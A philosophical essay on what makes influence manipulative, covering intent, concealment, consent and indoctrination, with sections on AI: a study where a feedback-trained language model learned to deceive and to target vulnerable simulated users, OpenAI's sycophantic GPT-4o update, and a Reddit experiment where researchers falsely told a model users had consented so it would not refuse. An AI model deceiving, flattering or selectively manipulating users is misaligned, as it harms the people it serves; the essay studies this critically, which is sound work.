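The child in the shop cried, got sweets and did it again, without having worked out beforehand that crying would succeed. Some software acquires its methods in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts on a digital platform's users and keeps whichever increase some behaviour, such as buying a product or staying on the platform. It could end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them on purpose. Some programs simply carry out their designers' manipulative plans, but the designers of this algorithm may not have planned or even foreseen those features.

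One could say that the algorithm manipulates no one because it intends nothing, or that it does manipulate people and so manipulation requires no intention. Many people find both answers hard to accept. As a compromise, Sven Nyholm proposed in 2022 that such systems exert "manipulation-like" influence. This term respects the difference between a person and a program, but that difference may matter little to a user who has lost a night's sleep to his phone.

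Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson wrote a paper called *Manipulative Machines* about this problem, which Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* summarises. They discuss an obvious way of dropping the requirement of intention, which is to say that manipulation is any influence that changes what someone wants while bypassing his rational decision-making. Their counterexample is a man called Daniel. Someone's behaviour floods him with a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. His desires have changed and his reason had no part in it, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. They conclude that we must either revise the definition, so that it includes the algorithms and excludes cases like Daniel's, or admit that we don't know what we mean when we say that machines manipulate us. They are optimistic about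 revising it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places them with those who think that manipulation in the fullest sense does require intent, and that machines manipulate in a looser one.)

On one promising revision, whether influence is manipulative depends on why it is there. Whoever set Daniel off didn't act that way because it would affect him, and would have done the same if it hadn't. The platform's notifications are there because they keep people on the platform, and the algorithm would have dropped the notifications if they had stopped doing so. The same is true of the child's crying and, if Manne is right about her, of Joan's gifts.

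*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger, bases its working definition on a similar idea. It defines a system as manipulative if the system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The incentive comes from training, which rewards some behaviors more than others. Because of the words "as if", applying the definition doesn't require deciding whether the system has a mind. An investigator can change the circumstances so that a message no longer has its effect on users, and see whether the system stops sending it. This is roughly the question about Joan and her cheerful relatives, but with software an investigator can run the experiment.

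A definition of this sort is still very broad if it doesn't require covertness. Some orchids attract male wasps by resembling the females, and they have this shape because it works, but the wasp has no moral claim against the orchid. A user's complaint about an algorithm has to be against somebody, most likely whoever built or deployed it without taking enough care over how it would influence people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions this option, which is close to Klenk's account but attributes the carelessness to the designer rather than the system.

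To judge a meditation app's reminders, Klenk suggests asking whether its designers would have chosen them even if the reminders gave users no insight into their reasons for meditating. If the designers only wanted people to open the app more often, the reminders are manipulative. He also thinks there may be an obstacle in principle to machines influencing people without manipulating them, because most machines cannot understand what causes what, let alone what is a reason for what. That argument is dated, since current language models can discuss a smoker's reasons for stopping in some detail, whatever one thinks they understand. But a system that can state reasons doesn't necessarily select a message because it states them. If the system learns only from which messages succeed, its training doesn't favour messages that inform people over messages that influence them without informing them.

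In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, and says that people's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. Technology can make injustices possible, so it can leave people manipulated even if nothing in it acted like a manipulator. The distinction is useful because a person can try to manipulate someone and fail. But injustice seems to be the wrong test for whether behaviour is manipulated. A woman who takes a badly paid job because better employers discriminate against her acts because of an injustice, though no one need have manipulated her. Whether the account avoids this problem depends on what "the relevant way" excludes.

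### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people without anyone designing it to. They took a fairly small model, the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, and trained it further to get good ratings from users. Other language models played the users. In the four settings they tested, the model acted as a sort of therapist, helped with bookings, advised people who were considering something harmful, or answered political questions.

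The system reliably learned to deceive and manipulate, although its training included no instruction to do so. It claimed that bookings had gone through when they had failed. It told one fictional user recovering from an addiction to take a little methamphetamine to get through his working week.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable to such tactics. The system learned to recognise these users and manipulate them, while treating the rest properly. This result bears most directly on intent, because the system acted as if it intended to manipulate, varying its behaviour according to whether manipulation would work. A system that had simply become worse at giving advice would have given bad advice to everyone. Because so few users were targeted, someone checking a sample of ordinary conversations could easily miss the problem. Further safety training, and using another model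 to filter out bad responses during training, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

The experiment had no human participants. The researchers wrote the simulated vulnerable users so that harmful responses could win their approval, and real people may be harder or easier to win over. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can produce manipulation when some users reward it, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens outside the laboratory.

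A milder case occurred outside the experiment, with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the model had started flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode does not isolate the cause as the experiment does.

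### Intent in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act can prohibit an AI system even if the company behind it did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

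"Or the effect" covers distortion that nobody intended, while "purposefully" seems to require that somebody chose the technique for what it does. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 reduce this conflict by interpreting "purposefully" broadly, so that a system can fall under the ban even if neither its provider nor the organisation using it intended any manipulation. The system might have learned manipulative techniques from its training data, for example, or from getting better ratings from people when it used them, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may give "purposefully" more weight.

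The Act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm either. But the ban requires actual or likely harm, so it is much narrower than the general right against manipulation that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed. If an app learned by trial and error to shame Ben out of smoking, and left him healthier and otherwise unharmed, Article 5(1)(a) would not forbid it, even if its makers didn't care how it persuaded him.

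## What was hidden: false pretences and undisclosed purposes

Someone trying to influence Ben could hide who she is, what she is trying to achieve, how she is doing it, or evidence for the other side. Ana hides her identity in case 4, where she poses as a doctor, and a purpose in case 3, where a maker of nicotine gum secretly pays her. She would be hiding her method if she noticed that Ben smokes less when he can't see an ashtray and quietly moved all the ashtrays into a cupboard. She would be hiding evidence if she knew that smokers develop Parkinson's disease less often than non-smokers and kept this from Ben because she thought he would make too much of it.

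Ana has to say something false only in case 4. In the others she can keep quiet, which is harder to object to because no one tells other people everything. If Ben complains about her silence, he has to explain why she owed him the information.

### Agreeing to one purpose and getting another

People usually agree to things for a purpose, and their agreement doesn't cover every purpose the same act might serve. A man who lends his neighbour his car so she can visit her mother has not agreed to her delivering parcels in it for money, even if she returns it undamaged with a full tank. So in case 3, it isn't enough for Ana to point out that Ben agreed to be coached and got good coaching.

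An undisclosed purpose can also spoil advice that the target otherwise welcomes. Ben can't check most of what Ana tells him as his coach, so he decides how far to rely on it partly by considering why she is telling him. If she recommends the gum, he takes this as a sign that it would help him. Her recommendation is a weaker sign if the manufacturer pays her, and Ben doesn't know that he should discount it. Ana may be certain, and even right, that she would have recommended the gum anyway, but Ben has had no chance to decide whether to believe that.

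In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) makes a similar point in Kant's terms. If two people deal with each other by standards they both know, and one departs from those standards for an end the other doesn't share, she may be treating him as a mere means.

Not every undeclared purpose does this. Ana might coach Ben partly to impress her sister, and he would hardly feel cheated if he found out. Moti Gorin has proposed a "transparency norm", quoted by Klenk, against hiding your intentions from someone when they are relevant to that person's own intentions or interests. The gum maker's money is relevant to Ben's interests, but the sister's admiration is not. Some cases will be doubtful, such as a coach who hopes that a successful client will bring her more clients. It then helps to consider why she keeps quiet. If Ana doesn't mention the money because Ben would trust her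 less if he knew, she evidently thinks it is relevant.

The problem with false pretences starts earlier. In case 4, Ben agreed to take advice from a doctor, not from Ana. Even if her advice was sound, he had no good reason to think so.

### Is manipulation just hidden influence?

Several writers have gone further and defined manipulation by what the target doesn't know. The political theorist Alan Ware gave an early version in 1981, which Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sets out as four conditions. A manipulates B if

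1. A succeeds in changing B's tastes, way of life or values, or what he chooses, or his reasons for choosing it and the weight he gives them;
2. A restricts or "structures" B's alternatives, for instance by withholding information, so that B is more likely to choose as A wishes;
3. B does not know, or does not understand, how A is affecting his choices; and
4. people would normally hold a moral agent in A's position responsible for the results.

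The third condition separates manipulation from other kinds of power. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) also defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The second half of this definition matters because people overlook a good deal that they would notice if they stopped to think.

These definitions fit the example of the ashtrays in the cupboard. They also explain why manipulation seems different from persuasion and coercion, since neither the charity worker Rick nor the robber Cody hid anything that mattered from Valerie.

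Belohrad and Whitfield think the manipulator's intention must be hidden, or at least deniable. But Noggle asks to whom it must be deniable, and how plausible the denial has to be. Ana's story about being a doctor might convince Ben but not his suspicious brother, and it would be odd if whether she had manipulated Ben depended on which of them we asked.

Noggle also has a more general objection, which seems to me the most damaging to all these views. People have reason to hide their intention to do almost anything that others would object to. A car thief hides his plans, for example, but secrecy isn't what makes car theft wrong. Similarly, a manipulator's secrecy might be a sign that she is doing something objectionable without being what makes it objectionable.

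There are also counterexamples in both directions. One is open nagging. In another, from Gorin, a man wants a promotion, and his only rival is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks, describes the pleasures of being drunk, and makes no secret of why. Eventually, during a bad week, she gives in. He hides neither his influence nor his intention, but it sounds right to say that he manipulated her.

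Influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative. Klenk gives the example of a nurse whose help a patient doesn't notice during an operation, although she isn't trying to hide it. A narrower formula of Alan Strudler's could exclude her. On his formula, a person is manipulated by a chain of events that has its effect only because he is unaware of it, and the nurse would help a patient just as much if he were watching her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) would also exclude her, since they describe online manipulation as covert influence that also exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

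Strudler's formula still covers surprise parties. A woman's friends tell her they are taking her out for a quiet dinner, and she goes only because she doesn't know that thirty people are waiting for her. Whether we call this harmless manipulation or no manipulation at all, we can't tell if she has anything to complain about just from the fact that the plan depended on her ignorance.

Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, influence stops being manipulative if the target notices it. A car salesman asks a customer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the more expensive model. On that view, if the customer sees what the salesman is doing, he hasn't been manipulated, even though the salesman has behaved in the same way. Klenk finds this implausible, and worries that it makes victims partly to blame for not being more alert.

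I think this objection is weaker than it looks. "Deceive" works the same way, since a liar whom nobody believes has lied but deceived no one. Klenk's own distinction between manipulative and manipulated behaviour would let him say the same about the salesman. And a person who falls for a lie is not at fault merely because he could have checked it, so the same should be true of someone who falls for a sales pitch. The open cases are a much better reason to reject the definition.

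### Leaving out the other side

The Parkinson's example is a problem for the view that arguing with a person is always respectful. Ana gives Ben true premises and good reasoning for a conclusion she sincerely believes, but she leaves something out.

Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". His own example is an argument about abortion, in which a woman with strong pro-choice views avoids mentioning certain facts about fetal development. The facts are true, but she thinks that they would mislead the man she is talking to. There are five conditions, all of them necessary:

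1. The persuader is trying to convince the other person of some claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and that reason supports it.
3. She knows of something true that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention this, because she is afraid that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave out such things.

The fourth condition allows much ordinary selectiveness. A speaker with five minutes may use them for her best arguments, and she has no duty to search her memory for objections. She may also skip a red herring to save time, as long as she isn't doing it to win. But she can't plead lack of time in a long conversation, and putting an awkward fact in the small print counts as suppressing it. If she knows that her listener already knows the fact, she can reasonably leave him to bring it up.

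The fifth condition excuses even more. Breakey describes four ways people can come to expect a one-sided case. Someone may tell them, as courts tell jurors that there are rules about what evidence they may hear. The speaker's job may be to take a side, as a salesman's or a politician's is. The argument may be so openly hostile that nobody would look to an opponent for help. Or the speaker's known expertise may make it obvious what she won't discuss, since nobody expects a geologist to argue for a flat earth.

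Many real conversations are less clear than this. A patient may expect his doctor to mention everything he would think relevant, while the doctor thinks she is there to recommend a treatment. If your best friend sells cars, you probably expect him to be franker with you than with other customers, and he may not realise it. Breakey thinks people can manipulate each other when expectations are this unclear, because an expectation has to be compelling before it excuses the persuader. Ana's position as Ben's coach is similarly unclear. Ben is paying for help to stop smoking, which might suggest that he expects encouragement and not a balanced review of tobacco. But if he asks her whether smoking has any benefits, he has made it clear that he wants to know.

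Breakey's explanation of why this is wrong, even if Ben ends up believing something true, is partly about consent. People who argue for a claim usually present themselves as frank and well informed because this makes them more convincing. The persuader takes advantage of that appearance while holding something back. She also decides how well the other person can reason, without letting him try. I find the second point more persuasive than the first when the persuader hasn't presented herself as impartial.

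Suppressing evidence also has a practical drawback, because a belief that someone holds because he hasn't heard the objections is fragile. If Ben later reads about Parkinson's disease in a newspaper, he may wonder what else Ana kept from him, and he won't have learned why the fact matters so little next to lung cancer and heart disease. Breakey allows that suppressing evidence might be justified in rare emergencies, and that teachers of young children may sometimes have to do it, but he doesn't think good results excuse it in ordinary life.

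This matters in case 6 because Ana could remove exactly the facts that would make Ben hesitate and still send him a message in which every word is true.

### The disclosure test

The disclosure test is one way to find out whether concealment matters. We ask whether the target would still accept the influence if told how and why it is being used.

Whether the target would accept an influence is a separate question from whether it passes what Breakey calls the "sunlight test". A practice fails that test if it can work only without the other person's understanding and consent. The surprise party fails because it can't work if the woman knows about it, but if she likes parties she would be quite happy to have friends who plan such things. The colleague who tempts the alcoholic doesn't rely on secrecy, but the alcoholic would certainly not accept what he is doing.

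The disclosure test is most useful as a check on oneself. If Ana winces when she imagines telling Ben about the gum money, that is a sign she may be manipulating him. But she has to imagine telling him exactly how she is paid, because "They pay me for every packet you buy" might bother him even if "I work with some companies in the field" would not.

Passing the test doesn't show that the person agreed. Suppose Ben is easy-going and would have said he didn't mind about the money. Ana still didn't ask him, and a guess that someone would agree is not the same as their agreement, especially when the person guessing stands to gain. Failing the test isn't conclusive either. Ben might refuse to take advice from Ana if he knew how she voted, but that doesn't mean she should have told him. People can also agree in advance to have something concealed from them, as patients in a drug trial do when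 they accept that they may get a placebo.

### Warning people about defaults

Psychologists have tested whether default options still influence people after disclosure. A default is whatever happens if a person does nothing, such as being enrolled in a pension scheme. Defaults affect what people choose, often without their noticing, and the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that such techniques "typically work best in the dark". He suspected that pupils who learned why a cafeteria had rearranged its food might go back to the unhealthy dishes. In 2011 a House of Lords committee also thought that telling people about an intervention directly might make it less effective. Partly for that reason, it was willing to accept interventions that a perceptive person could spot, though it thought direct disclosure ethically preferable.

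Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, tested this with advance directives, the documents in which people record what treatment they want if they become too ill to say. The participants, Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers with an average age of about 50, each filled in a hypothetical directive online. (The article gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) The directive covered an overall goal for care and five specific treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. On half of the forms the researchers had already ticked the answers that favoured prolonging life, and on the other half those that favoured comfort. Anyone who disagreed could tick a different box and initial it.

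The researchers told some participants about the defaults before they filled in the form and told the rest afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked in advance. The table shows what percentage of the answers about the five treatments favoured comfort.

| When participants learned of the default | Form | Comfort default | Prolonging default | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
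| Not yet told | First | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| Beforehand | First | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Afterwards | Second, no default | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |
| Beforehand | Second, no default | 53.8 | 45.4 | 8.4 |

The default shifted choices by about 17 points among people who didn't know about it and about 10 points among people who did. Among those who found out afterwards and could start again on a clean form, choices still differed by 11 points depending on which form they had seen first. The default hardly affected the choice of overall goal. More than three quarters of the participants chose comfort whatever the form suggested, presumably because they had already made up their minds.

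Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the effect survived, but it was much smaller. Among people who knew in advance, it was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of the five treatments. The warning was also mild. It explained what a default is and that other participants had the opposite one, but not that defaults tend to sway people. There was also no motive to disclose, since the researchers had assigned the defaults at random. They conjecture that the effect would have held up even better if participants had heard that policymakers chose the default on purpose, which may be true of people who trust policymakers.

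Newer evidence is thin. One worry is reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. Chew (2023) examined its role in a study of disclosed defaults with 343 people, but this was a conference poster and is too preliminary to settle much.

If the result holds up, a default can work without being hidden, and a hospital that wants to use one loses its best excuse for keeping quiet about it. But a disclosed default may still be manipulative. Klenk imagines a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Allen Wood found it "more appalling than reassuring" that people can be manipulated without being deceived. Someone who sees an influence but can't resist it may be worse off than someone who could have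 resisted it had he known.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In April 2025 its moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its users with comments written by language models. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, dates the experiment from November 2024 to March 2025, and The Decoder puts the number of comments at 1,783. The forum had 3.8 million users at the time, according to Ho (2025), and its rules banned undisclosed AI-generated comments.

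According to the moderators' post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *META* (2025), the researchers did not tell anyone that the commenters were machines or that there was an experiment. The accounts also posed as people who did not exist, including a male survivor of statutory rape who described what had happened to him when he was 15, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Nor did the researchers disclose that one language model had guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the people who started the discussions from their posting histories, so that another could tailor its arguments to them.

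The researchers also gave the model a false account. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the model's instructions said the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. The users had done neither, and the statement was presumably there to stop the model from refusing.

The researchers contacted the moderators in March, as a disclosure step in a study that the university's ethics commission had approved. They admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised. In their defence, they said that the people concerned had asked for arguments against their own views, that a member of the team had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. They also said that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your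 View?* (2025), mentions the danger of malicious actors using such models to manipulate public opinion.

They also claimed in their draft, according to the news site iAfrica, that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones and that users never voiced a suspicion that they were talking to a machine. The team never published the study, so these figures have not been peer reviewed, and the moderators doubted the design because it used several different models. Some of the persuasion may also have come from the invented life stories, such as that of a rape survivor, so comparing those comments with ordinary users' comments doesn't show much about which were better argued.

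The moderators said they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They filed an ethics complaint and requested a public apology, an internal review and a promise that researchers would get moderators' consent in future. They also asked the university to prevent publication. They complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again. They pointed out that OpenAI had recently studied persuasion without unwitting participants, by using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

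The commission replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It said it would be stricter in future and would coordinate with online communities beforehand. But it had no legal power to block publication, and the university thought blocking it would be disproportionate because it considered the project's insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands. A university spokesperson then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Swissinfo found that a data protection official was also concerned about the profiling of users.

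The university mainly argued that the experiment did little harm. That may be true, but the complaint was that people had not agreed to take part. The researchers' remark that people were asking for arguments is a better defence, because a forum called "change my view" is a very clear invitation to persuade. But the invitation was for other people to join a discussion, and the experiment was a hidden extra, like the gum money.

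The invented identities seem worse than the hidden authorship. Most people on Reddit use pseudonyms, and the soundness of an argument about tax policy doesn't depend on whether a person or a computer wrote it. But when a man describes being 15 and confused about whether he had consented, readers have only his word for it, and his account is evidence only if he exists. The researchers could have left out the life stories and still tested whether a machine can argue well.

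Their claim that disclosure would have ruined the study is harder to assess. If the researchers meant that people would respond differently to comments they knew came from a machine, they were admitting that users cared about what was being concealed. Organisers of drug trials face a similar problem, and they solve it by asking patients beforehand to accept not knowing which pill they will get. The researchers could have asked for volunteers willing to have some unlabelled AI comments among their replies. That would have been slower, and the volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary users. Permission from the moderators would have been quicker to get, though it isn't obvious that a few moderators can consent on behalf of 3.8 million people.

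## What was agreed to: teaching, coaching and therapy

The Reddit users never agreed to take part in an experiment, but in case 2 Ben hires Ana because he wants her to change him. People pay piano teachers and see therapists for similar reasons. They often can't judge the methods beforehand, since someone who knew enough to judge a piano teacher's methods might not need the lessons.

A simple proposal is that changing someone is acceptable when he explicitly wanted the change and the influencer adds nothing to it. A man who asks a doctor how to beat an addiction that is ruining his life is asking for help in changing his own desires, and it would be odd to call the doctor's help manipulation. The proposal is harder to apply to schoolchildren, who mostly don't ask for their lessons, and to some adults, who want a result without knowing what it will take.

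### Four ways to tell teaching from indoctrination

Pupils rarely choose what they learn, so philosophers of education needed a test other than consent to separate teaching from indoctrination. Huttunen (2016), in *Habermas and the Problem of Indoctrination*, reports that the New Zealand philosopher Ivan Snook sorted the proposed criteria into four classes: what the teacher teaches, how she teaches it, how it affects the pupils, and what she intends.

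Suppose a teacher gives twelve-year-olds a lesson on why democracy is the fairest way to run a country. She tells them about people who couldn't vote out a cruel ruler, has the class elect a captain, and answers questions. She hopes they will leave believing democracy is fair. Is she indoctrinating them?

John Wilson, who reopened the debate in 1964, thought the answer depended on the content rather than the method. According to *The Concept of Indoctrination* (Lang, 1971), he noticed that small children can't discuss what they ought to do, so even good teachers have to use methods that look like indoctrination. He considered mathematics and Latin grammar certain, but thought a "sane and sensible" person who knew all the relevant facts and arguments might still reject a religious, political or moral belief. By this test, the lesson on democracy is suspect. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare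 replied that teachers of Catholic doctrine consider themselves sane and sensible, and don't regard their doctrine as uncertain.

Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, raises another difficulty with defining indoctrination by its content. If teaching an ideology is always indoctrination, so is ordinary civic education. Counting only false or unjustified ideologies doesn't help much, because reasonable people disagree about which those are. The definition also puts a civics teacher in the same category as a colleague who makes pupils chant that democracy is fair until they stop asking questions.

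The colleague's method is clearly worse. Ranalli describes a "rationality-bypassing" theory, on which teachers indoctrinate when they get pupils to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it. R. F. Atkinson drew a similar contrast in 1965. He thought an instructor offers proofs or evidence suited to the subject and seeks no more conviction than they warrant, whereas an indoctrinator will use any procedure that works. Klenk later described manipulation in a similar way, as carelessness about reasons. But an indoctrinator can use arguments too. Ranalli mentions pupils who learn that God exists, along with arguments for it and rebuttals to the usual challenges. If the teacher gave her class a ready answer to every critic of democracy, her pupils might end up harder to reason with than the children who had only chanted.

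This suggests identifying indoctrination by its result. William Hare (2007), in *Ideological Indoctrination and Teacher Education*, holds that students are indoctrinated when they can no longer assess what they are learning or seriously consider alternatives. Ranalli favours a theory of this kind, though he points out that closed-mindedness sometimes seems harmless, as when children won't listen to arguments that the Earth is flat.

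A more practical problem is that parents, friends and television also influence pupils. If one of the twelve-year-olds grows up unable to consider any criticism of democracy, the lesson may not be the cause. Barbara Peterson made this objection, and Burtt (2007), in *Intention Is Not Enough*, replied that teachers' intentions are just as hard to discover. Burtt also thinks teaching should be judged over the whole relationship between teacher and pupils, rather than lesson by lesson. He would ask whether the teacher's conduct over that time tends to give pupils a habit of believing things on grounds other than evidence. By this standard one lesson on democracy could hardly indoctrinate anyone, which seems right.

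### Believing something, and believing it whatever the evidence

Snook's own answer was intention. A teacher indoctrinates, he held, if she teaches something intending that her pupils believe it "regardless of the evidence".

The last four words matter because almost every teacher intends pupils to believe things. A geography teacher wants her class to believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and she wants this because it is true. If the capital moved, she would want them to change their minds. An indoctrinator wants the belief to survive any evidence his pupils might meet. While the evidence stays the same, both teachers want the same belief, so their lessons may look identical. The lessons are more likely to differ when a pupil raises an awkward fact. If a pupil in the lesson on democracy points out that democratic Athens put Socrates to death, the teacher's response will show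 a good deal about the teacher's intentions.

R. M. Hare distinguished education from indoctrination by the educator's aim. He admitted to influencing his own children by non-rational means, chiefly example and surroundings, but he wanted them to think for themselves about morality as soon as possible. A parent who used the same methods to teach the same principles, but wanted the child never to question them, would be indoctrinating. Hare thought an educator would be pleased to find himself talking to an equal who disagreed with everything he had ever said.

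J. P. White set a stricter standard. In a passage that Lang (2009) quotes, he says that a child should believe something only if he has come to see good grounds for it. This is too strict a rule for every lesson, unless a child's trust in his father counts as good grounds for keeping away from the road. But it is close to Hare's view if it describes where teaching should eventually lead.

Burtt objects that intention is neither sufficient nor necessary for indoctrination. An incompetent teacher may try to indoctrinate her class and fail because the pupils see through her. A devout teacher may be so sure of her religion that she expects any evidence to support it. She gives reasons and doesn't want her pupils to ignore evidence, but because she has authority over them and chooses what they hear, they end up closed to anything that counts against her view. Casement (1983), in *Another Look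 At Indoctrination*, also denies that intention is necessary and complains that the debate neglected the learner's experience. A teacher may not even know what she is doing, as in Witmer's (2023) example of someone who unconsciously makes a disapproving or disgusted face on hearing certain ideas.

Snook tried to cover such teachers by distinguishing two senses of "intend". A man who practises the trumpet in a crowded block of flats at two in the morning intends, in the strong sense, only to practise. In a weak sense he also intends to disturb his neighbours, because he ought to have foreseen that he would. A reviewer replied that it would be more accurate to call the man culpably ignorant, which seems right. A teacher who has never wondered why nobody in her class disagrees with her may be badly at fault, but stretching the word "intend" doesn't make the fault any clearer. Baron's reckless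 manipulators raise the same difficulty. A teacher's intention helps to decide how much to blame her, but a pupil whose mind she has closed has much the same complaint whether or not she meant to do it.

Sonia Maria Pavel doubts that any of these criteria can work. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (2026), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, she considers what a primary school teacher should put on the classroom walls. A flag may seem nationalistic. A teacher in Idaho got into trouble for a sign that read "Everyone is welcome here" above drawings of raised hands in various skin tones. Bare walls would influence the children too. It is also unclear what it would mean for a seven-year-old to be open-minded about the flag, since school is supposed to develop the ability to reflect on such things. Pavel concludes that we can't avoid arguing about what children should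 learn, and that talk of indoctrination is often a way of pretending to avoid that argument.

Pavel is right that no school can do without non-rational influence, but that doesn't make all such influence equally acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a useful comparison with a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Pavel's objection to the result criterion is better. People worry much more about closed-minded devotion to a religion than about closed-minded devotion to individual liberty, so even deciding which closed minds are a problem requires a judgement about what is worth believing.

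### How much does consent have to cover?

An adult can agree to let someone change him, but he has to agree to more than the goal. Ben wants to stop smoking, yet he would have a complaint if Ana, his coach, got him to stop by secretly persuading his girlfriend to threaten to leave. He doesn't have to agree to every step, because a coach decides what to say next by listening, and even a surgeon doesn't ask permission for each stitch. Ben should know what Ana is trying to change and roughly how, and she should ask him separately about anything unusually intrusive, such as building a detailed model of his mind. She also has to get his agreement fairly, so if she frightened him into hiring her, she can't defend the coaching by saying that he asked for it.

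Some methods stop working when the influencer explains them. Patricia Greenspan, in a paper for the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, gives the example of cheering up a friend by drawing attention to the good things in his life. If he is in a mood to dwell on his misfortunes, announcing the plan may ruin it. Greenspan also mentions teachers who hide their doubts about their subject to avoid discouraging beginners.

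Consent can cover such methods if the person accepts the concealment beforehand, as in a placebo trial. Ben might ask Ana not to tell him how many people relapse until he has gone a month without a cigarette. This lets her keep quiet about one discouraging subject, and he can ask her about it afterwards. General permission to tell him whatever works would be much harder to defend, because he could hardly foresee what he was permitting.

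Greenspan suggests that it may sometimes be enough for the target to laugh about the method later. One psychology class conditioned its behaviourist professor to move out of the corner where he liked to stand, and no harm came of it. But later approval is weak evidence when the influence has changed the attitudes the person uses to judge it. If a therapist made his clients more trusting, they would probably be grateful whether or not he deserved their trust.

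The same problem affects any attempt to justify a child's upbringing by what the child will think of it as an adult, because successful indoctrination produces adults who approve of their education. Lang's thesis opens with some lines of Dryden's about people who believe things "because they were so bred". A better test is whether an upbringing leaves the child able to reject it, which is what Hare wanted. Lang objected that on Hare's view we would have to wait until children grew up to know whether they had been indoctrinated. But we can see whether a father explains more as his daughter gets older, and how he responds when she argues, while she is still a child.

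Educators also can't wait for children's consent before teaching them. Ranalli describes a "paradox of indoctrination" in which education aims at rationally held beliefs, but pupils have to accept some principles of reasoning before they can evaluate anything, including those principles. Children would never become able to give or refuse consent without some teaching that they can't yet assess.

### Wanting to become a different person

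Adults can be in a similar position. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who are trying to acquire a value they do not yet fully understand. She defines aspiration as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new (quoted in Katsafanas, 2019, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*).

A review of *Aspiration* in *The Philosophical Quarterly* describes Gina, a student considering a music appreciation course. She doesn't value classical music very much, but she has caught glimpses of something in it and hopes the course will show her more. She can't say what she hopes to gain, because if she knew, she would already value it. The simple proposal about consent seems to fail here, because nobody thinks it wrong to teach Gina, even though she can't explicitly want the change her teacher will try to bring about.

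Callard answers that aspirants act on "proleptic" reasons, which they recognise as defective versions of reasons they expect to grasp later. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Aspiration*, she doesn't think that they make one great decision and then wait for it to transform them. Thomason's review of the book gives the example of people who decide to become parents. They imagine it, read about it and spend time with other people's children, and the moment of decision is only one part of a gradual change.

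If this is right, Gina's consent can be gradual too. She agrees to something vague on the first day, but she understands more each week and can agree again or stop. Her teacher should make stopping easy. If Gina says after a term that she still gets nothing from classical music, the teacher shouldn't treat this as proof that she needs another term.

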